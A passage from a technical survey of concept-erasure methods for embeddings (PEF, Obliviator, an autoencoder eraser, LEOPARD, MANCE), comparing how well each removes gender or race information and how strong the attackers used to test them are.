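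PEF uses a greedy algorithm that gives a good approximation. It repeatedly takes the vector and the code with the most unassigned probability and assigns the pair as much as both have left. *Minimum-Entropy Coupling Approximation Guarantees Beyond the Majorization Barrier* (Compton, Katz and colleagues, 2023) proves that for two distributions, the result is always within about 0.53 bits of the minimum. A poor coupling reduces utility but never causes a leak, because every coupling gives the codes the target distribution in each group.

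The target itself is harder to choose. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues want the distribution Q that maximises

H(Q) − Σ P(C=c)·H_min(P_c, Q)

where P_c is the distribution of X in group c and H_min is the entropy of the best coupling. They have no formula for H_min that would allow gradient descent, and even evaluating it at one target is expensive. They therefore try each group's own distribution as the target, along with a candidate from Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the targets tested so far and uses it to choose the next. They describe the best target for unequal groups as an open question.

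### A third code reaches the bound

The question has a simple answer if the eraser may use more codes. In the example, three are enough. The table shows what percentage of each group goes from each vector to each code:

| | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, vector a | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Women, vector b | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Men, vector c | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Men, vector d | 0 | 0 | 25 |

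Half of each group has code 1, and a quarter has each of the other two, so R is independent of gender. Within each group, every code comes from only one vector, so R and gender together determine X, and all 0.91 bits are preserved. Two codes can preserve at most 0.66 bits, so Bayesian optimisation over two-code targets could not have found this solution.

The same idea works for any finite, known distributions with disjoint supports. Each group is represented by a line of length 1, divided into one segment per vector, and each segment is as long as its vector's probability. The lines are laid side by side, and all of them are cut wherever any of them has a boundary. Pieces at the same position share a code, so each code has the same probability in every group. The eraser sends a vector to the code of one of the pieces in its segment, chosen at random in proportion to their lengths. With n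 vectors in total across k groups, this needs at most n − k + 1 codes, without a minimum-entropy coupling or a search for a target.

Zamani, Oechtering and Skoglund (2022) had already proved the general result in *On the Privacy-Utility Trade-off With and Without Direct Access to the Private Data*. If X determines C, a label-free eraser can always keep H(X|C) bits, or H(X|C) + ε bits if it may leak ε bits about C. The lower edge of the funnel is therefore always attainable under PEF's assumptions. Finding the best target remains difficult only if the designer limits the number of codes.

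### Experiments

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues first tested PEF on synthetic data that met their assumptions. They placed two groups on separate finite sets of points in three dimensions and drew 10,000 samples from each group. The groups had matching probabilities in two versions, one uniform and one Gaussian, and different probabilities in a third. They estimated leakage and utility using Xu and colleagues' measure of usable information, training neural networks to predict the group and the original point from R.

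They compared PEF with five other methods. LEACE and INLP are linear. INLP repeatedly trains a linear classifier for the concept and projects out the direction that classifier uses. FaRM and KRaM train nonlinear erasers with objectives based on how many bits it takes to encode the vectors to a given precision. DCA optimises an approximation to the mutual information terms in the funnel.

The linear methods and DCA kept much of X but leaked a lot about C. FaRM and KRaM leaked little but lost most of the utility, and in plots their outputs collapsed into a small region. PEF showed no leakage in any version and reached the bound when the groups' probabilities matched. When they didn't match, PEF fell short of the bound, and Bayesian optimisation helped only slightly. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues say they expected this shortfall, but an eraser with more codes could have avoided it.

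The next two tests used real embeddings. One removed gender from GloVe word vectors, and the other removed religion from embeddings of online comments in the Jigsaw dataset, which had six groups: Buddhist, Christian, Hindu, Jewish, Muslim and others. The comment embeddings, which the paper calls GPT-4 representations, came from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and had 3,072 coordinates. Mutual information with X is hard to estimate in so many dimensions, so the tests measured utility by how accurately a neural network could reconstruct X from R, using mean squared error.

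On both datasets, PEF leaked less than every other method, with reconstruction errors similar to those of FaRM, KRaM and DCA. Bayesian optimisation slightly reduced leakage on GloVe but made no difference on the comments, where one group's own distribution was a better target than any the search found. A network trained on the erased comment embeddings predicted toxicity with only slightly higher error, and its scores depended less on religion than with any other method.

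### When the designer has to estimate the probabilities

The proof of perfect erasure doesn't carry over to these real embeddings, because nobody knows their distributions. PEF estimates them with kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump around every data point and adds the bumps together. In hundreds of dimensions, such estimates can need impossible amounts of data (see the section on measuring dependence). Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that PEF loses slight utility because the true distributions are unknown, but errors in the estimates can also cause leaks.

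Suppose the designer uses the three-code eraser above, but vectors c and d actually have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 instead of 0.75 and 0.25. Code 3 then goes to 30% of men and 25% of women, and an attacker can guess gender correctly 52.5% of the time. More generally, if an eraser is perfect for the estimated distributions P̂₀ and P̂₁, the data-processing and triangle inequalities give

TV(R | C=0, R | C=1) ≤ TV(P₀, P̂₀) + TV(P₁, P̂₁)

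where P₀ and P₁ are the true distributions. Small errors therefore cause only small leaks. To turn this into a certificate, however, the designer would need a reliable upper bound on the estimation errors, and a finite sample can't provide one without further assumptions.

### Vectors that weren't in the table

A finite list of vectors is a reasonable model for a fixed vocabulary but not for biographies, because almost every new biography produces a vector that isn't on the list. Treating a dataset as the whole population makes erasure look easier than it is. If a dataset contains equally many women and men and all their vectors are different, the designer can pair each woman with a man and give both the same code. R is then independent of gender within the dataset, whatever the biographies contain, but the pairing doesn't specify a code for a new biography.

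The proof doesn't guarantee erasure if the designer gives a new vector the code of its nearest neighbour in the table. A new woman's nearest neighbour may be a man, and the probabilities of the codes may differ between new women and new men. PEF is label-free only because X identifies the group, so extending it to new vectors requires a rule that infers the group correctly.

### When the groups overlap

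A biography with its pronouns removed can describe a woman or a man. If biographies of women and men can produce the same vector, X no longer determines C. The bound H(X|C) still holds, but an eraser without access to the labels may not be able to reach it.

*On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation* (Rassouli and Gündüz, 2017) shows how to calculate the exact maximum of I(R;X) when X and C take finitely many values and their joint distribution is known. R is independent of C if, for every code, the people with that code have the same mix of groups as the whole population. This puts linear constraints on the distribution of X given each code, so the permitted distributions form a polytope, a region with flat sides and finitely many corners. Maximising I(R;X) means minimising the average entropy of X given the code. Since entropy is concave, an optimal eraser uses only distributions at the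 corners. Choosing how often to use each corner is then a linear program, which standard software solves exactly.

In one of their examples, X has four values with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛. The share of people in the first group is 30%, 80%, 50% and 40% for these values. The best eraser uses three codes and keeps 0.91 bits, well below the bound of 1.31. (The match with the previous example's 0.91 is a coincidence.)

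This method also requires a lot of computation for large tables. With two groups, a corner generally combines one value of X that is relatively more common in the first group with one that is relatively more common in the second, so a table of 15,000 vectors could have about 56 million corners. With six groups, there could be far more.

It can also matter that the set of representations is finite. Rassouli and Gündüz prove that if X is a single number and is jointly Gaussian with a correlated numerical concept, such as age, a label-free eraser must discard everything about X to make its output fully independent of the concept. An oracle eraser can keep some of that information.

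### The same bits in the wrong places

Mutual information doesn't depend on where the vectors lie. In the example with four corners, an eraser can keep either the first or the second coordinate, and both choices keep 1 bit. If the task is to predict the sign of the first coordinate, keeping that coordinate allows perfect predictions, while keeping the second allows only guessing.

The choice matters more with larger tables. Suppose women's vectors lie on one line and men's on another, with 100 equally likely positions on each. An eraser that pairs women and men at the same position keeps log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits, and R is the position. Another eraser leaves women's positions unchanged but pairs them one-to-one with men's positions at random. Its output also keeps 6.64 bits and is just as independent of gender.

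Suppose the task is to predict whether someone is in the upper half of their line. With the first eraser, a classifier can always be right. With the second, the woman and man who share a code are in the same half only about half the time, so even a classifier that treats every code separately can be right only about 75% of the time. The correlation between R and the original position also falls from 1 to about 0.5, which makes a linear model much less useful. The two groups have equal base rates for this task, so the loss comes entirely from the pairing.

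The reconstruction and toxicity tests on real embeddings measure whether R remains useful to ordinary models, but the objective that defines PEF doesn't reward this. A designer with two equally large groups of equally likely vectors could choose the pairing that minimises the total squared distance between partners. This pairing keeps the same number of bits, and finding it is an assignment problem, which computers can solve exactly for thousands of vectors.

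## Obliviator and later methods that hold attackers near chance

PEF requires the probability of every representation, which nobody knows for embeddings of real text. Researchers can instead train an eraser on samples and then attack the result. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, by Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, describes one such eraser, Obliviator, which brought nonlinear attackers close to chance on datasets where the best earlier methods had left them 8 to 14 percentage points above it.

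### How Obliviator works

Obliviator looks for an eraser f that leaves no covariance between any function of R and any function of C:

min over f, max over g and h: Cov( h(f(X)), g(C) )

Both g and h come from the function spaces of characteristic kernels and have norm 1. If the maximum is zero, R and C are independent. Because h takes R as input, every kernel value changes whenever f changes, and the best f has no closed form. Sadeghi and colleagues avoided this problem by not applying another kernel to R.

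Akbari and colleagues replace the inner maximum with HSIC. They also add terms that favour keeping useful information, because a constant R would otherwise be a perfect solution. The problem is still non-convex, so they work towards a solution in rounds.

Each round starts from a representation Xᵢ, with X₁ = X. A network with one hidden layer of 256 units turns it into Zᵢ, and training minimises

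HSIC(Zᵢ, C) − a·HSIC(Zᵢ, Xᵢ) − b·HSIC(Zᵢ, X) − t·HSIC(Zᵢ, Y)

The positive weights a, b and t are fixed in advance. Without task labels, the last term drops out. Even with task labels, the two middle terms help, because HSIC sums many forms of dependence into one number and training tends to lose the weak ones. For example, a feature that helps predict occupation may contribute little to HSIC(Zᵢ, Y) but more to HSIC(Zᵢ, X).

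The second half of the round rearranges Zᵢ so that the next network can find the useful information more easily. Let Σ(A) be the matrix of covariances between the kernel features of a variable A and those of Zᵢ. A function of Zᵢ is then a vector w of weights on its features, and Obliviator looks for the vectors that maximise

‖Σ(Xᵢ)w‖² + b′·‖Σ(X)w‖² + t′·‖Σ(Y)w‖² subject to Σ(C)w = 0 and ‖w‖ = 1

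Within the set of vectors that satisfy the constraint, this is an ordinary eigenvalue problem. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues become the coordinates of Xᵢ₊₁, and the next round begins.

For gender, the constraint only requires each new coordinate to have the same mean for women and men, so this step by itself would be another linear erasure in a kernel's feature space, much like kSAL. The next network has to remove whatever nonlinear dependence remains.

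The repetition was necessary. When Akbari and colleagues trained a single network on the same loss, with either one or four hidden layers, accuracy on gender and occupation fell at first, then levelled off and oscillated without reaching full erasure. The last few points of gender accuracy also take the longest to remove. On BERT embeddings of the biographies, erasure took about eight minutes on one graphics processor, and two thirds of that time went into lowering gender accuracy from 60% to chance. When the BERT model was fine-tuned to predict occupation and the method used task labels, erasure took 98 minutes, and 95% of that time was spent after gender accuracy had fallen below 63%.

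### What the erasure cost

The tests used *Bias in Bios* and the sentiment and mention tasks on DIAL tweets from Elazar and Goldberg's study. They compared Obliviator with methods including INLP, kSAL, FaRM, KRaM and an adversarial method called AdS. On fine-tuned BERT embeddings, with task labels available, the best of these other methods still left attackers 14 points above chance for gender in the biographies, 13 for race on the sentiment task and 12 for race on the mention task. On frozen BERT embeddings without task labels, the gaps were 8, 9 and 12 points. Obliviator brought attackers to about chance in all six cases.

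Task labels made a large difference for the tweets. With fine-tuned BERT and labels, Obliviator removed race with little loss of accuracy at predicting sentiment or mentions. Labels mattered less for the biographies with frozen embeddings. Akbari and colleagues suggest that X encodes 28 occupations more strongly than a yes/no label, so the terms that preserve X already protect much of the relevant information.

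The trade-off between erasing gender and preserving occupation information also depended on the language model. It was almost the same for GPT-2 embeddings as for BERT's, and better for Llama-3.2-1B's. On DeepSeek-LLM-7B embeddings, with task labels, occupation accuracy had declined only mildly when erasure was complete. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned, not necessarily an inherent link between gender and occupation.

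### How much of the cost is unavoidable

Part of the link is inherent, because women and men hold some occupations at different rates. Zhao and Gordon's floor depends only on those rates, so a better embedding can approach it but not go below it. The DeepSeek result can show that BERT's losses were larger than the floor required.

Published predictions allow a rough estimate of the floor. Saillenfest and Lemberger trained an occupation classifier on unedited BERT embeddings and compared how often it predicted each occupation for women and for men. The differences added up to 0.57. If the true occupation shares differ by about as much, full independence requires the two groups' error rates to add up to at least 0.285, which limits accuracy to about 86% when both groups count equally.

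Classifiers reach only about 80% accuracy on unedited BERT embeddings and 85% on DeepSeek's, so base rates alone don't force a loss of accuracy on either. The errors that independence requires may still affect people the classifier had previously labeled correctly. If an embedding allowed 95% accuracy, that accuracy would have to fall by about nine percentage points.

This estimate supports Akbari and colleagues' main point that most of the occupation accuracy lost on BERT's embeddings was not due to different base rates. But their trade-off curves depend on the erasure method as well as on what the language model has learned. The eraser of Simai and colleagues kept at least 13 points more occupation accuracy on the same BERT embeddings, so much of Obliviator's loss came from the method. The DeepSeek result also looks less favourable in Simai and colleagues' comparison. At about 57% gender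 accuracy, Obliviator kept at most about 70% occupation accuracy, 15 points below the unedited embeddings.

In another experiment, Akbari and colleagues changed the base rates by resampling the DIAL sentiment data. They raised the share of happy tweets written in African-American English and lowered its share of the sad ones by the same amount. Without using sentiment labels, they then erased race from embeddings produced by DeepMoji, a network trained to predict emojis. The last column of the table applies Zhao and Gordon's theorem to tweets with the same skew, assuming that both dialects are equally common.

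| African-American English among happy tweets | Sentiment accuracy before erasure | Sentiment accuracy when race accuracy is 55% | Ceiling under full independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% | 100% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% | 90% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% | 80% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% | 70% |

Base rates can't explain the whole loss in the last row. Accuracy ended 12 points below the ceiling, and the true ceiling is higher because some race information remained. If the test tweets weren't skewed, an eraser that achieved full independence on the skewed data could still allow 81% accuracy.

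Akbari and colleagues attribute the worsening to bias in the estimate of HSIC, since a skewed sample misrepresents the true dependence between race and the embeddings. That explanation is incomplete, because sentiment really does predict race in the skewed data. Even an exact value of HSIC would penalise an eraser for keeping sentiment, so more tweets with the same skew wouldn't help.

### Reconstructing X from R and the concept

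Simai and colleagues keep Obliviator's penalty on HSIC(R, C) but preserve information in a different way. Their method is an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained to compress a vector and then reconstruct it. The encoder is the eraser f, which produces an R with 512 coordinates. The decoder d receives both R and the true concept and tries to recover X. Training minimises

average of ‖X − d(R, C)‖² + λ·HSIC(R, C)

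Since the decoder receives the gender separately, R can omit it without making reconstruction worse. The eraser doesn't need a new person's gender, because only the decoder uses C.

Simai and colleagues use reconstruction to keep as much of X as possible. As with PEF, an R that is independent of C keeps H(X|C) bits of X, minus whatever uncertainty about X remains once R and C are known, so the eraser must make X as predictable as possible from R and C together. Obliviator instead uses HSIC(R, X), which doesn't always rise with the information kept. Multiplying R by a small constant lowers HSIC towards zero but leaves I(R;X) unchanged. Obliviator normalises its vectors to prevent this, but Simai and colleagues point out that normalisation doesn't make HSIC and I(R;X) agree in general.

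They also prove a theorem about the ideal case. Suppose that X = g(U, C), where g is one-to-one and U stands for all the content of X apart from the concept. Suppose also that U is independent of C and that all variables are discrete. If the decoder always recovers X exactly and R is independent of C, then

I(R;X) = H(X|C) = H(U)

and no other deterministic label-free eraser with an independent output keeps more information about X.

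The theorem assumes that R and C are independent and shows that, in that case, nothing more could have been preserved. It doesn't show that training leads to such an R. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees describe representations that meet the two conditions, and that training a non-convex objective on a finite sample may not reach them.

The assumption about U is strong. The vector g(u, c) has probability P(U=u) within group c, so every group must have the same list of probabilities. PEF can pair vectors one-to-one exactly when this condition holds. If U includes a person's occupation, each occupation must be as common among women as among men, which is not true in the biographies.

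Simai and colleagues call the assumption idealised, and they simulated violations of it. U had three independent normal coordinates, and the concept had four values that depended on the first coordinate with adjustable strength. A neural network trained to recover the concept from R stayed at chance (25%) throughout. R kept the two unrelated coordinates almost completely and kept less of the first as the dependence grew. This is how a good eraser should behave, but the simulated X had only 16 dimensions and a known, simple structure.

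A second result covers imperfect reconstruction. Suppose that when two nearby values of X have the same C, their values of U are at most L times as far apart as the values of X. Then a mean squared reconstruction error of ε lets someone with R and C recover U with a mean squared error of at most L²ε. This limits the loss of useful content whether or not R and C are independent, but it doesn't limit leakage when HSIC is small and nonzero.

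The table compares the two methods on the biographies. Obliviator's lower figure is without task labels and its higher figure is with them. The autoencoder never used task labels.

| Embeddings | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy, autoencoder | Occupation accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

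Always guessing "man" is right 53.7% of the time, so the Llama row shows partial erasure. On the mention task, the autoencoder matched the version of Obliviator that used task labels, and on sentiment it did better when little race information remained. Simai and colleagues trained each configuration five times and reported the run with the best trade-off. They did this for every method, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but all the numbers are best cases.

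### Matching distributions with a projection

Saillenfest and Lemberger use a much simpler eraser, an orthogonal projection that keeps r directions of X and deletes the rest. Their method, LEOPARD, writes the projection as UUᵀ, where U here is a matrix with r columns. It adjusts U by gradient descent to minimise

MMD²(women, men) + γ·‖UᵀU − I‖²

The first term measures how far apart the two groups' distributions are after projection, and the second keeps the columns of U close to orthonormal. The kernel is a sum of five Gaussian kernels, with bandwidths from an eighth to twice the average distance between points, so the loss responds to differences at several scales. An orthogonal projection can't shrink everything to a point, as an unrestricted network could, and it leaves distances within the remaining subspace unchanged.

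Gaussian kernels should detect differences between means, but in practice the method had trouble removing strong linear signals. Saillenfest and Lemberger therefore added a version that first applies an orthogonal form of LEACE. On BERT embeddings of the biographies, this version lowered gender accuracy to 55.9% with 150 of the 768 directions left, while occupation accuracy fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. With 50 directions left, both accuracies were 54.1%. FaRM and KRaM left gender accuracy higher and occupation accuracy lower than the version with 150 directions did, though FaRM did better than that version on a measure that combines a probe's accuracy with the effort needed to train it.

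LEOPARD's results for race were weaker. With only 15 directions left, attackers recovered race from the DIAL tweets 57.2% of the time, compared with 53.7% for both FaRM and KRaM, and LEOPARD's sentiment accuracy was also lower. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute this to the limits of linear projections when a model encodes a concept nonlinearly. This is consistent with the calculation for groups with different covariances, where an affine eraser may have to delete half of all directions to stop even quadratic attackers.

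LEOPARD does not guarantee erasure against nonlinear attackers. Its expected loss is zero only if the two distributions match, but training just makes an estimate of that loss small.

*MANCE* (2026) addresses the damage that erasure does to other information. It assumes that natural representations lie near a curved surface, or manifold, and that edits which stay on this surface preserve the other information they encode. The method estimates the surface around each vector from neighbouring vectors. It then moves the vector to make the concept harder for a nonlinear probe to detect, leaving out the part of the movement that would take the vector off the surface.

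The experiments covered 119 settings, including gender, safety and sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user) in 13 language models, and 40 attributes of celebrity photographs. Adding the restriction to the surface improved earlier erasure methods at the same level of damage to other information, and restricted edits gave a better trade-off between erasure and damage than unrestricted ones. This is broad evidence that the restriction limits damage, but weaker evidence of complete erasure, because the edits follow a trained probe and can't target information that the probe can't detect. *MANCE* leaves the connection between the accuracy of the estimated surface and any erasure guarantee to future work.

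### How strong were the attackers?

Akbari and colleagues, Simai and colleagues, and Saillenfest and Lemberger all trained new attackers after erasure, which avoids the mistake that Elazar and Goldberg exposed in 2018, but their attackers differ in strength. Saillenfest and Lemberger used a standard neural network from the scikit-learn library and averaged its accuracy over five runs. Akbari and colleagues trained ten attackers on each representation and reported the highest accuracy. Three were neural networks with two hidden layers, and seven were support vector machines with Gaussian kernels, which classify a point by its similarity to selected training points.

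One of Akbari and colleagues' own experiments showed why it helps to test with different kinds of attackers. After erasure by a single network with four hidden layers, the neural attackers scored at chance on gender, but a support vector machine reached about 80%. When Akbari and colleagues then used the eigenvalue step to reduce the dimensions of the same representation, the neural attackers also scored about 80%. The erasure had left the gender information in the representation, in a form that was hard for neural networks to learn.

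Simai and colleagues found a similar case while comparing methods for making a language model less toxic. One method, MiMiC, applies an affine map to the model's internal states. New attackers recovered the original toxicity label from the edited states 71.3% of the time, and 84.9% of the time after the researchers inverted the map. Inverting a map adds no information, so the first attackers had missed recoverable information in the edited states.

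Some of the evidence for Obliviator is stronger. A neural network with five hidden layers had trouble fitting gender even on its training data, where its accuracy fell close to chance. The eigenvalue step can also leave very few dimensions. At one stage, R had three coordinates, which allowed about 85% accuracy for occupation and 60% for gender. Hundreds of thousands of data points cover a three-dimensional space densely, so a leak that varies smoothly would be hard to miss.

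However, the fairness results for the biographies suggest that some gender information remained. If R were independent of gender, an occupation classifier would predict each occupation equally often for women and men. After Obliviator had edited the BERT embeddings, the average difference over the 28 occupations was 0.0147, down from 0.0204. These differences add up to 0.41, so if women and men were equally common, an attacker who saw only the predicted occupation could identify gender about 60% of the time. This measurement may come from a round before gender accuracy reached chance. If it doesn't, all ten attackers missed gender information that was present in the occupation classifier's predictions.

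The data available to an attacker matter as much as the choice of classifier. Elazar and Goldberg's test on unseen tweets showed that an eraser fits its own training examples best. Neither Akbari and colleagues nor Simai and colleagues describe a test in which attackers trained on examples the eraser had not seen.

Even small gaps above chance can be more than sampling error. On a test set of 100,000 biographies, the standard error of an accuracy is about 0.16 points. With its strongest published setting on BERT, the autoencoder left gender accuracy at 54.7%, one point above the majority rate. That gap is about six standard errors, so sampling error is unlikely to explain it. Simai and colleagues also tested other attackers on the tweets from the mention task, where chance is 50.1%. A neural network with four hidden layers scored 52.9%, a support vector machine 56.0%, and a nearest-neighbour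 classifier, the simplest of the three, 57.3%.

They also tested directly whether R was independent of race, using an HSIC permutation test on 20 separate subsamples of held-out tweets. The false-alarm rate was 5%, so about one rejection in 20 would be expected if R were independent of race. With 1,000 tweets per subsample, the test never rejected independence on either task. With 2,000 it rejected 4 times in 20 on each task, and with 5,000 it rejected 13 times on the mention task and 10 times on sentiment. R therefore still depended on race, but subsamples of 1,000 tweets were too small for the test to detect it.
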